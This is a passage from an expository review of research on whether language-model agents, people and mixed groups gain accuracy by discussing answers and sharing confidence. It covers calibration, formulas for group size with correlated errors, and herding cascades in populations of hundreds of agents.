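Students rated their confidence from 1 to 5. For the model groups, Sheffer and colleagues used sampled confidence over five runs, which also gave a number from 1 to 5. The models were then prompted to evaluate each other's answers critically, exchanged six messages, and answered again.

Accuracy in the table is that of the initially better member in pairs and of the majority vote in trios.

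| | Model pairs | Model trio | Human trios | Human-model pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Two of Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | All three models | Medical students | A medical student and GPT-4 Turbo |
| Questions | 200 from public tests | The same 200 | 42 on internal medicine | 50 on paediatrics, of which students chose some to discuss |
| Potential gain, in points | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.9 | 8.0 |
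| Potential gain using both sides' confidence | 0.5 | 1.0 | 5.7 | 10.7 |
| % correct before | 80.3 | 78.0 | 78.6 | 76.8 |
| % correct after | 77.7 | 78.5 | 85.5 | 82.7 |

The potential gain in human trios came from 28 cases in which the dissenter gave the highest possible confidence rating. The dissenter was right in 20 of these cases and the majority in 8, so following the dissenter would have produced a net gain of 12 correct answers out of 420. In one of the printed discussions, the dissenter was both right and the most confident member, and the other two adopted that answer. The least confident member wrote "I honestly have no idea," and nobody stated their confidence as a number.

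The students gained 6.9 points, more than they could have gained by choosing between their first answers on confidence alone. They must also have used something else, presumably each other's reasons. A second attempt doesn't explain the gain, because individual accuracy rose from 75.4% to 85.2% among students who talked, but only from 76.6% to 77.3% among those who answered the questions twice on their own.

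In the model pairs, the weaker model improved from 71.9% to 78.0% while the stronger one got worse, so both ended at about the same accuracy. In the trio, the two weaker models also improved and the strongest got worse. The three started at 82.5%, 75.2% and 70.6% and finished at 78.5%, 80.0% and 78.0%, all close to the 78.0% that a vote would have scored before the discussion. There was no reflection control for the models, so some of the weaker models' improvement may have come from answering again.

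There is stronger evidence that discussion fails to help the better model than that it makes the model less accurate. When Sheffer and colleagues repeated the experiment at two other randomness settings, with GPT-4.1 in place of o3, the better model's accuracy changed by −0.7 and +1.2 points, neither a statistically significant change. With three older, cheaper models, the better model's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 66.8%.

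One of the repeated trios had a potential gain of 2.1 points, and its majority vote rose from 72.5% to 77.0%, although its best member fell from 78.0% to 73.5%. This is a single trio on 200 questions, but the result is more consistent with the potential-gain measure than with the idea that models can't gain from talking to each other.

### Other differences between the groups

The four experiments differed in more than whether people took part. The human trios discussed two-option questions in Hebrew, while the model groups answered English questions with four to ten options. The mixed pairs used an older model than the model groups did. Sheffer and colleagues therefore treat comparisons across settings as descriptive.

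The mixed pairs probably had more to gain from discussion because students chose which questions to discuss. The analysis covers 562 of the 1,550 cases in which a student faced a question. Students and the model had initially disagreed on 64% of the discussed questions, compared with 24% of those where the student only read the model's opening answer, and more disagreement leaves more room for one side to correct the other. The 8.0 points correspond to 45 extra right answers, or 2.9 points if spread over all 1,550 cases.

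Students also improved on questions where they only read the model's opening answer, without a discussion. Their accuracy rose from 76.7% to 90.8%, about the same as the model's. They may have learned mainly that the model was usually right, although these questions were easier and were not randomly assigned.

The model's own improvement in these pairs is hard to interpret too. GPT-4 Turbo gave its first answer as a short text message in Hebrew, but before its final answer, a prompt told it to think step by step. That prompt may have improved its answer even without the student's input.

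Sheffer and colleagues asked the model each question ten more times and counted its confidence as low when at most four of those runs agreed with its opening answer. The potential gain came from 106 questions on which the better member, usually the model, had low confidence. The better member was right on 26 of them and its partner on 71. A vote over the model's own runs might have corrected some of these errors without a student.

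The measure is also a weak predictor for individual groups. Across 56 groups, each extra point of potential gain went with 0.43 points of actual gain. When Sheffer and colleagues fitted this relationship to four fifths of the groups and tested it on the rest, it reduced the squared prediction error by only 9% compared with predicting the average gain. Each group answered few questions, so much of the variation was noise that no measure could predict. But if a measure mainly separates groups with people from groups without them, any other difference between the experiments could explain its success.

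Other studies gave people and models the same questions, which removes one of these differences. In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) collected diagnoses for 2,133 written cases from physicians and five models, including GPT-4. When a model left the right diagnosis off its list of five, an individual physician named it 30% to 38% of the time. Combining physicians' lists with models' lists gave more accurate diagnoses than combining lists from physicians alone or models alone.

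Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, asked neuroscientists and three Llama 2 models which of two abstracts reported a study's real results. The neuroscientists were less accurate than the models, but adding one person's judgement improved every team of models when a program weighted each judgement by confidence. When the program ignored confidence, adding a person no longer reliably helped. The models tended to find the same questions difficult, while the people struggled with different ones.

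So even on the same set of questions, people seem to get some right that models get wrong, and vice versa. However, neither study included a discussion, and all of their models are now old.

### What a potential gain of zero rules out

Sheffer and colleagues measured each model's confidence but never showed it to the model's partners. The prompt also didn't ask the models to say how sure they were, while the instructions for the human trios did ask this of people. The experiment therefore doesn't test whether sharing confidence would have helped the models.

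The zero still matters because it was fixed before the discussion began. At every level of the better model's confidence, its partner was right no more often than it was, so its own confidence alone, even if known exactly and used perfectly, would never have justified switching answers. The best possible rule using both models' confidence would have gained half a point on these questions.

This agrees with Moran and Whiting, who found pairwise calibration close to zero for most pairs of models. It also shows why the two-person formula, which assumes that partners err independently, can't be applied directly to models.

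The problem doesn't seem to be that models ignore their own uncertainty, either. In all four settings, agents that disagreed with a partner were more likely to switch when their own confidence was low. But for the model pairs, low confidence didn't predict which questions the partner did better on.

The limit applies only to this way of measuring confidence. Five runs can distinguish only a few levels, and the models' confidence never fell below 2 out of 5. Token probabilities might show smaller differences in confidence between questions. The models could also have gained from each other's arguments, as the students apparently did.

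Language models may have a good deal to gain from discussion. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) had teams of four models discuss 100 problems from each of several tests. The table shows the percentage correct on GPQA and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from many fields.

| | GPQA | Humanity's Last Exam |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 78.0 | 29.0 |
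| Team after discussion | 76.0 | 28.0 |
| Team told which model is the expert on each problem | 83.0 | 36.0 |
| At least one model right | 88.8 | 47.5 |

The team did slightly worse than its best member on both tests, although another member was often right when the best one was wrong. Telling the team whom to trust helped, but its score stayed well below the last row. That row includes lucky guesses, since at least one of four agents guessing independently on a four-option question would be right 68% of the time. But even when a member reached the right answer by reasoning, the team would have had trouble recognising it.

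A model's confidence may not be a good guide to when another model can correct it. In *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), a program used a small model's confidence to decide when to pass a question to a larger one. On a multilingual exam test, the larger model corrected a fair number of the small model's errors, but the small model's confidence predicted those errors barely better than chance.

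### A program that combines two models' confidence

*Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) reports more encouraging results for pairs of models. Two models answer separately, read each other's answer and reasoning once, and answer again. A program corrects each model's confidence using questions with known answers, as Lin and Hooi did for their debating pairs. It then uses the corrected confidence in all these answers to choose a final answer and estimate how likely it is to be right.

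Their main method has two steps:

1. For each model, the program keeps the first answer unless the model's confidence has risen by more than a threshold after reading its peer. It learns this threshold from questions with known answers.
2. It compares the two answers that remain. If they agree, it combines their confidence into a higher figure. If they differ, it takes the more confident answer and lowers its confidence to allow for the other model's disagreement.

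In the second step, the program adds the two models' log-odds when they agree and subtracts them when they disagree. Take two answers with confidence of 90% and 60%. If they are the same, and the models err independently, the combined confidence is

(0.9 × 0.6) / (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4) = 0.93.

If they differ and exactly one is right, the program chooses the first answer, with confidence

(0.9 × 0.4) / (0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 0.86.

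Models that have read each other's reasoning don't err independently, so these figures are too high. Elahi and colleagues therefore multiply the combined log-odds by a discount they fit to questions with known answers. The median discount was 0.65, which lowers 93% to 84% and 86% to 76%. The discount makes the confidence better calibrated but never changes the chosen answer.

They also tested a weighted vote over all four answers, two from before the exchange and two from after it. The program learns a weight for each model's first and second answers.

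Elahi and colleagues tested 30 pairs of open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on five tests: college exam questions from MMLU, yes-or-no reading questions, two tests of recognising a writer's stance, and one of recognising hate speech. They measured accuracy with a weighted F1 score, which accounts for both missed and false labels. To measure how well confidence ranked the answers, they discarded the least confident answers step by step and averaged the accuracy of those that remained.

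The table compares each method with the better model in the pair answering alone. The figures are averages over the five tests, calculated from the published results.

| | Accuracy (F1), token probabilities | Accuracy (F1), stated confidence | Ranking, token probabilities | Ranking, stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary debate | −3.6 | −3.6 | +0.2 | −1.8 |
| Debate only when first answers differ | +1.0 | +1.0 | +4.5 | +1.7 |
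| Two-step method | +0.7 | +1.2 | +7.5 | +4.7 |
| Weighted vote over four answers | +1.3 | +1.3 | +6.8 | +3.0 |

Combining confidence made the ranking much better but added only about a point to accuracy. Limiting debate to disagreements did about as well on accuracy. Ordinary debate raised the MMLU score by 4.4 points but lowered scores by 6 to 8 points on the two stance tests, where the right label is more a matter of judgement.

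Elahi and colleagues also ran a version of Lin and Hooi's system, but their version scored about as badly as ordinary debate. It never showed the models each other's confidence and only picked the more confident answer at the end, so it didn't test the gains that Lin and Hooi reported for two agents.

Most of the improvement in ranking didn't require the models to talk. The ranking was almost as good when the program skipped the exchange and combined the two first answers. With token probabilities, the full method's median advantage over this version was 0.08 points, which was not statistically significant. With stated confidence, it was 0.45 points, which was significant but small. These figures don't support Elahi and colleagues' description of the version without debate as substantially less effective. Leaving out the combination step and keeping only the threshold reduced performance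 far more, by 4.1 and 2.1 points respectively.

### Better confidence without better answers

Two models can give more useful confidence together than either gives alone, much more so in some cases, without getting more questions right. Suppose two agents answer questions with two options, each is right 70% of the time independently of the other, and both always state 70% confidence. Their potential gain is zero, because neither is ever more likely to be right than the other. They agree on 58% of the questions and are right on 84% of those. On the rest, choosing either agent is right half the time. Overall accuracy stays at 70%, but a person who sees where the agents disagree knows which answers to check.

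This can explain most of the apparent conflict. Sheffer and colleagues asked whether the better agent would get more questions right, while the largest gains that Elahi and colleagues found were in ranking answers by how likely they are to be right. A program like Elahi and colleagues' could probably have improved the ranking in Sheffer and colleagues' model pairs too. But if it chose between the first answers using the same sampled confidence, and followed one rule for all three pairs, it could have raised accuracy by at most half a point.

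The results still differ on MMLU, where the two-step method gained 1.9 points with token probabilities and 3.4 with stated confidence. The models in those pairs scored only 43% to 63% alone, and weaker models may have more to gain from each other. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often give the same wrong answer, and do so more often when both are accurate overall. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that errors become more alike as models become more capable, and that harder questions explain little of the trend. If this trend has continued, pairs of today's strongest models may have even less to gain than the pairs that Sheffer and colleagues tested.

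Calculating the potential gain for each of Elahi and colleagues' 30 pairs could allow a direct comparison of the two sets of results. If accuracy rose mainly in pairs with a high potential gain, the two explanations agree. If it rose just as much in pairs with no potential gain, the extra accuracy must have come from something else, such as the models' arguments or a finer measure of confidence.

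A stronger test would choose pairs for their potential gain, which Sheffer and colleagues didn't do. *The Best Second Opinion Is Right Where the Primary Is Wrong* (2026) suggests a way to choose them. In labelling words and phrases in a text, choosing a partner that tends to be right where the first model is wrong worked better than choosing the most accurate partner or the one that differs most in general. The models in that study didn't discuss their answers. If pairs chosen this way had a high potential gain but still didn't improve when they talked, the cause would be the discussion rather than the models' knowledge.

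## What changes when more agents take part

Another agent adds little if it fails on the same questions as the agents already in the group. Migdał and colleagues extended the formula for two people who share confidence to groups of any size. The extended formula shows what extra members could add under good conditions, but it assumes that members' errors are independent. Correlated errors shrink the gain so much that a large group can do worse than a pair whose errors are independent.

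### The formula for a larger group

As in a pair, the group adds up its members' confidence reports, each with one unit of noise, and goes with the sign of the total. With *n* independent reports, the noise comes to √*n* units instead of √2, so the group's sensitivity is

(s₁ + s₂ + … + sₙ)/√*n*,

which for equal members comes to *s*√*n*.

A larger group can include weaker members and still outperform its best one. Suppose the best member has a sensitivity of 1 and all the others have the same lower value. The group outperforms its best member when that value exceeds 1/(√*n* + 1), which is 0.41 for two members, 0.37 for three and 0.24 for ten. But adding a member helps only if its sensitivity is more than about half the average of the existing members, and a weaker newcomer can make the group worse.

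Now suppose the members' noise is correlated, with the same correlation *ρ* between every two of them. The variance of the total is *n* from the members' own noise, plus *ρ* for each of the *n*(*n* − 1) ordered pairs, or *n*(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) altogether. The signal is still *ns*. Dividing it by the square root of the variance gives

*s*√(*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)).

The table shows the sensitivity of a group of equal members as a multiple of a single member's sensitivity. The first row uses Migdał and colleagues' formula for a majority vote, in which a pair that disagrees chooses between its two answers at random.

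| | 2 members | 3 members | 10 members | Very many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote, independent noise | 1.00 | 1.50 | 2.46 | no limit |
| Shared confidence, independent noise | 1.41 | 1.73 | 3.16 | no limit |
| Shared confidence, *ρ* = 0.2 | 1.29 | 1.46 | 1.89 | 2.24 |
| Shared confidence, *ρ* = 0.6 | 1.12 | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.29 |

With a correlation of 0.6 between members, even an unlimited number of them does worse than two independent members. If one member is right 70% of the time at a given level of difficulty, two such members are right 72% of the time and ten are right 74% of the time. If the members were independent, two would be right 77% of the time and ten would be right 95% of the time.

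The first two rows also show that the advantage of sharing confidence over voting is largest in pairs, at 41%. It falls to 15% in trios, because three members already have a majority to follow, and settles at about 25% in large groups. This fits the smaller gain Lin and Hooi found with three agents.

The correlation of 0.6 is only an illustration, because it describes noise in a two-choice visual task, and language models answering exam questions may not behave this way. However, the fraction under the square root has the same form as Batra and colleagues' number of effective independent voters, and they found that agents' correctness was much more correlated in debates than when agents revised alone. So a group's *ρ* rises when its agents influence each other, and the formula gives only the benefit of adding up the reports they made before doing so.

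A group's sensitivity also depends on how it combines its members' reports. Migdał and colleagues considered a group that adds one member at a time and gives each newcomer as much weight as all the earlier members together. Because of this weighting, the group's sensitivity never exceeds 2.41 times one member's, even with independent noise. If members instead combine in pairs, then pairs of pairs, a group of *n* = 4, 8 or 16 members keeps the full gain of √*n*. Herding is the opposite of the growing group's problem, because latecomers who follow the group add almost nothing of their own.

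### Two to six agents

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, varied the number of agents in the kind of debate that Du and colleagues introduced. Copies of Llama-3.1-8B worked on competition mathematics problems from a collection called MATH, and copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which can read images, worked on problems with pictures from MathVista. These are the percentages correct after two rounds:

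| Agents | MATH | MathVista |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 53.4 | 66.6 |
| 3 | 55.8 | 67.8 |
| 4 | 53.4 | 67.2 |
| 5 | 57.0 | 66.4 |
| 6 | 56.6 | 70.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that adding agents generally helps, but their scores support this only weakly. Each score comes from 500 questions and has a standard error of about two points, so the rise from 53.4% to 56.6% on MATH could be due to chance. On MathVista, scores barely change until a sixth agent is added.

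A larger group also starts with more answers, which would help even if the agents never read each other's. Li and colleagues explain the benefit of more agents this way, saying that a larger group is more likely to include an agent with the right reasoning. On MATH, a single answer scored about 48%, a vote over five independent answers from the same Llama model scored 56.8%, and a debate among five agents, who wrote twice as many responses, scored 57.0%. Voting without any exchange therefore achieved nearly all of the gain from five agents. On MathVista, the vote scored 67.0% and the debate 66.4%.

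Across five models and seven text-only tests, a three-agent debate using six responses scored on average between 0.2 points lower and 1.3 points higher than a vote over five answers. Ferreira and colleagues found similar results when they matched the number of responses exactly.

Adding agents could make right answers come up more often without improving the group's ability to recognise them. Li and colleagues read 100 failed debates from the methods they tested. In 65%, agents had reinforced each other's wrong assumptions. In another 17%, a right answer came up during the debate but was not selected in the final step.

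Mixing different models is an obvious way to lower the correlation between agents. In three-agent debates on MATH, MMLU and a medical exam, mixed groups averaged 72.9%, the same as groups of copies of the best model. Groups of copies of the worst model averaged 63.6%. Mixing thus made up for the weaker models, but any differences between the models' errors didn't raise accuracy above that of the simpler option, three copies of the best model.

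### Why other experiments disagree

Tillmann reviewed work up to early 2025 and found no agreement on the best number of agents. Several teams reported a peak at three or four, and Ju and colleagues reported a large drop in accuracy between five and ten. But Du and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics kept rising up to seven agents, and the GroupDebate system improved up to eight, though each gain was smaller. Many of these papers give no margins of error, so some of the peaks may be noise like that visible in Li and colleagues' figures.

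The amount of text agents have to read probably explains some of the differences. When ten agents all read each other's responses, each reads nine, and the total reading grows roughly with the square of the number of agents. GroupDebate splits agents into small groups that pass on only summaries. MacNet connects over a thousand agents by strictly limiting how much of the conversation each one passes on. In other work that Tillmann describes, up to 40 agents voted without debating, and accuracy still rose steadily but modestly.

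Researchers also tend to change other things when they add agents. In Pecher (2026), *Social Reasoning in Machines*, every agent criticises every other agent in each round, so one question takes *n* + *rn*² prompts for *n* agents and *r* rounds. Pecher compares two agents over ten rounds (42 prompts per question) with eight agents over three rounds (200 prompts per question). The pair is a very small and a very large model from Mistral, while the group of eight includes several other strong models. Any difference between the two groups could therefore come from the models or the number of rounds rather than the number of agents.

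### Populations of 720 agents

Influence cannot pass through many agents in a small group. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, studied longer chains of influence in populations of hundreds of agents that acted one after another. Herding on this scale is called a cascade. An option that takes an early lead attracts more choices, which increase its lead.

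They adapted Music Lab, an online experiment that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. People could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some could not see what other people chose. The rest entered one of eight parallel "worlds", each showing how many times its own earlier visitors had downloaded each song. All eight worlds had the same songs and started with zero downloads, so if different songs became hits in different worlds, a song's appeal alone could not explain its success.

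For the version with language models, a music generator wrote 48 new songs, so that no model could have seen them or learned how popular they were. The agents read lyrics and heard no music. Each agent took one turn:

1. The prompt gives the agent an age, gender, country and two favourite genres of music.
2. The agent sees all 48 titles and picks four.
3. It reads the lyrics of those four songs and decides whether to recommend each one.
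4. The program adds one to the count of every song it recommends, and the next agent takes its turn.

Hashemi and colleagues ran this separately with 13 models, from the small Gemma 3 4B to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model had one independent world of 1,440 agents that saw no counts, and sixteen worlds of 720 agents that did. Eight of the sixteen listed the songs in random order, and the other eight listed the most recommended songs first. In total, the experiment used 168,480 agents. They never exchanged messages and learned about each other only through the counts and the order of the list.

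Popularity could affect both which lyrics each agent read and how the agent judged them, because the counts were visible in both steps. A song that nobody picked could not get a recommendation, however good its lyrics were.

### Measuring inequality and unpredictability

Both main measures in the original Music Lab start from a song's market share *p*, its share of all the recommendations in its world. Inequality is the Gini coefficient,

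G = (1/2*K*) × Σᵢ Σⱼ |pᵢ − pⱼ|,

where *K* is the number of songs and the sum covers every ordered pair of them. It is 0 when all songs have equal shares. If 12 of the 48 songs divided all the recommendations equally and the others got none, it would be 0.75.

Unpredictability measures how much a song's share of recommendations differs between worlds. For each song, it is the average difference across all 28 pairs of the eight worlds. If a song gets 10% of recommendations in one world and 2% in another, the difference for that pair is 8 percentage points. The overall figure is the average over all 48 songs. For the independent world, the researchers repeatedly split its 1,440 agents into two random halves and compared the two halves.

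Inequality can be high while unpredictability is low, as when the same ten songs win in every world. If a different ten songs win in each world, both are high, and which songs win depends on what the first few agents happened to choose.

Seeing the counts raised inequality in 12 of the 13 models, and sorting the list by popularity raised it in all of them:

| | Gini without counts | Rise with counts | Rise with counts and sorted list |
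|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.187 | 0.153 | 0.311 |
| Five reasoning models | 0.528 | 0.129 | 0.194 |
| Eight other models | 0.395 | 0.342 | 0.443 |

The first column shows that agents with different invented ages, countries and tastes agreed on songs far more than people did, even before they knew anything about each other's choices. Averaged over all 13 models, recommendations were about as unequal as if 27 songs had shared them equally. With a list sorted by popularity, that number fell to about ten.

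Unpredictability was close to zero for every model in the independent worlds, and it rose in all 13 when they saw the counts. The reasoning models were then somewhat more unpredictable than people on average, and the other models were more than twice as unpredictable as people. With a sorted list, though, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were slightly more predictable than people.

### Early choices and later corrections

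Hashemi and colleagues then compared two predictors of a song's success: its share in the independent world, which they call intrinsic appeal, and its share among the first 30 agents in the same world. The table gives correlations for each.

| | Appeal, random order | Appeal, sorted list | First 30, random order | First 30, sorted list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.56 | 0.32 | 0.72 |
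| Reasoning models | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Other models | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.93 |

The most extreme case was Gemma 3 4B with a sorted list. The first 30 agents' choices correlated with those of the other 690 at 0.998, while appeal correlated with success at only 0.118.

A high correlation in the last two columns doesn't always mean that the agents influenced each other. Copies of one model have similar tastes, so the choices of 30 copies can predict fairly well what the others would choose anyway. This probably explains part of the correlation for reasoning models, whose choices also stayed close to appeal. It can't explain Gemma's results, where the early choices prevailed even though they differed widely from what the model preferred on its own.

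Human cascades tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 human worlds, the later half of the choices followed appeal more closely than the earlier half. With counts in random order, the rank correlation rose from 0.63 to 0.77. Among language models, the correlation rose in some worlds and fell in others, and the average change with a sorted list was close to zero. But a population that starts close to its own preferences has less to correct, and longer runs might still have brought corrections.

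Models with higher scores on a general index of capability strayed less from their independent choices. The rank correlation across the 13 models was −0.85 with a sorted list and −0.55 with random order, though the second just missed statistical significance. Reasoning models also scored higher on the index, so it is unclear whether capability, reasoning or something else about these models makes the difference. If the trend continues, newer models should be harder to sway in similar tasks.

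### How far the comparison with people goes

People listened to songs, chose how many to try and decided whether to download them, while agents read the lyrics of a fixed four songs and decided whether to recommend them. When the order was random, people also saw the songs in a grid and agents saw them in a list. Because of these differences, Hashemi and colleagues treat the human figures as a rough benchmark and call for a matched experiment with people. When they let agents read 12 songs instead of four, influence weakened but the main patterns remained, so the size of the effects depends partly on how many songs agents read.

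People also preferred songs near the top of a list even when its order was random, while most models had little such preference. Part of the human effect with a sorted list may therefore come from position rather than popularity. If so, people respond less to popularity than they appear to, and the gap between people and models is larger than it appears. The comparison with random order avoids this problem because a popular song was as likely to be at the bottom as at the top.

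Songs have no correct answer. A song's appeal is only how much a model tends to recommend it when it sees no counts, so a population that moves away from appeal hasn't made an error. The result about unpredictability applies more easily to questions with a right answer. If eight groups of the same agents settled on different answers to such a question, at most one could be right. But agents could check an answer to such a question for themselves, which might stop a cascade before it grew.

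Hashemi and colleagues cite two studies of larger groups. Han and colleagues gave seven agents a misinformation task and found that when the agents were more densely connected, they agreed faster but were more likely to agree confidently on something false. Zhong and colleagues had 100 agents rate a film in turn, showing each the average rating so far, and the agents' ratings stayed close to that average.

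The agents in the song experiment also shared counts of their choices but not their confidence. A count of 50 doesn't distinguish strong recommendations from weak ones or show how many of the 50 agents were following earlier agents. Confidence could in principle supply some of that information. But if agents became more confident because a song was already popular, adding up their confidence would only speed up the cascade.

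### Agents that know different things

In all of these experiments, every agent has the same question and material. There is more reason to use a larger group when each member has facts that the others lack. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) used groups of two or three agents to test when sharing confidence is enough to combine such facts.

In one task, three agents each read a private sensor that is right 70% of the time, and all of them see the result of a shared inspection. Suppose the prior probability of a fault is 50%, the inspection is right 80% of the time, and the inspection and all three sensors indicate a fault. From its own sensor and the inspection, each agent should put the odds of a fault at 4 × 7/3, or about 9.3 to 1, which is a probability of 90%. Multiplying the three agents' odds gives over 800 to 1, but this counts the inspection three times.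 Dividing by 4 twice removes the extra two counts and gives about 51 to 1, or 98%. With this correction, a program given only the agents' probabilities matched the exact answer for both Qwen models on all 32 patterns of evidence.

The correction works because the program has exact information about what the agents share. But copies of one language model share all their training, and no one can work out how many times the same mistaken belief has been counted in their confidence.

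In other cases, agents' confidence contains none of the information they need. Suppose one agent knows which of two types of connector a customer ordered, and another knows which type the warehouse delivered. Without the other's fact, each should estimate a 50% chance that they match. The agents learn nothing by exchanging these perfectly calibrated estimates, but they can settle the question by telling each other the connector types.

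Chu and Shen measure the information lost in this way by subtracting the lowest average log loss possible from all the facts from the lowest possible from exact probability reports. (Log loss is a penalty for giving a low probability to what actually happens.) For the connectors, the difference is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the reports are no better than a coin toss. In nine tasks built to lose different amounts of information, the measured penalty for Qwen3.5-27B was within 0.02 of the predicted one.

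A more realistic version added capacity and temperature limits to the connector type, along with irrelevant details. Combining the agents' probabilities gave 44 right answers out of 60. When a program passed the underlying facts to a final model, the model got all 60 right. Both Qwen models had reported exact probabilities, so better calibration couldn't have raised the score from 44 to 60.

Sending facts is also difficult because an agent must know which facts the others need. In a third task, one agent had an error code and the other had a manual with 16 or 64 entries, and messages were limited to 64 tokens. When the agent with the code spoke first, the pair answered all 100 questions correctly. When the agent with the manual had to send entries without knowing the code, the pair scored 74. Packing the whole manual into a compact code removed the advantage of having the agent with the error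 code speak first. With a manual of 1,024 entries, however, Qwen3.5-27B received everything it needed but still got 3 of 25 questions wrong until the researchers gave it more room to reason.

These tasks are artificial, and Chu and Shen name HiddenBench, a benchmark for groups with distributed information, as a natural next test. Their results also limit where the formula for *n* members applies. The formula treats each report as a noisy reading of the same quantity, but an agent that holds one half of an answer has no such reading to report.

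### Which steps have been tested with confidence

Lin and Hooi compared two agents with three, using calibrated confidence. Zhu and colleagues' agents shared trained confidence in groups of five, and the ten agents in *The Cost of Consensus* shared raw stated confidence. These groups differ in their models, training and questions, so comparing them doesn't show the effect of group size. *The Cost of Consensus* varied how many peers each agent read, but this did not make debate better than having agents revise alone. Sheffer and colleagues' three agents did not share confidence.

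The clearest experiments on group size did not include confidence. Li and colleagues went from two agents to six, sharing only answers and reasons, and Hashemi and colleagues compared agents that saw hundreds of earlier choices with agents that saw none. These results don't show whether calibrated confidence becomes more useful as a group grows from three agents to ten, as it would if their errors were independent, or stops adding anything, as it would if their errors were highly correlated. They also don't show whether a population that saw confidence next to each count would correct choices that became popular early by chance or adopt them faster.
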